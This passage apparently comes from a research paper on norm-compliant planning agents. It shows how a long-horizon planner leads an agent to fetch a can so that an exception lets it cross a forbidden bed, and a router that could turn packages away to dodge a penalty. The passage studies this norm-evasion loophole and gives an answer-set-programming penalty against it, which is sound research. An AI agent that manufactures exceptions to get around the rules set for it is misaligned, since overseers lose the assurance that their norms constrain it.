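With a horizon of at least six steps and a reward for reaching the target quickly, the planner sends the agent to fetch the can. The policy never learned that the can was useful, but the solver finds the plan because the plan incurs no penalty. A one-step filter would only keep the agent off the bed, and the agent would pick up the can only by chance. A long horizon can therefore help an agent get around a norm as well as comply with one.

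Adam and Eiter's tests could not reveal this, because none of their norms had an exception that the agent could bring about. The router example comes closest to having one. If the router were free to turn government packages away, the planner would have a reason to do so, because only early removal has a penalty.

In answer set programming, one could borrow the order of criteria from Lex. Violations would go at level 3, the use of an exception that the agent itself created at level 2, and the policy's ranking at level 1:

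```
:~ on_bed(T), can(T), not can(0). [1@2,T]
```

This penalises crossing the bed with a can that the agent did not have when the plan began. It works for a single plan, but the agent plans again after every step. Once it has picked up the can, `can(0)` is true in the next plan and the penalty disappears. The surrounding software would have to record that the agent fetched the can during this run, and why, because crossing the bed is more justified if the agent needed the can to water a plant.
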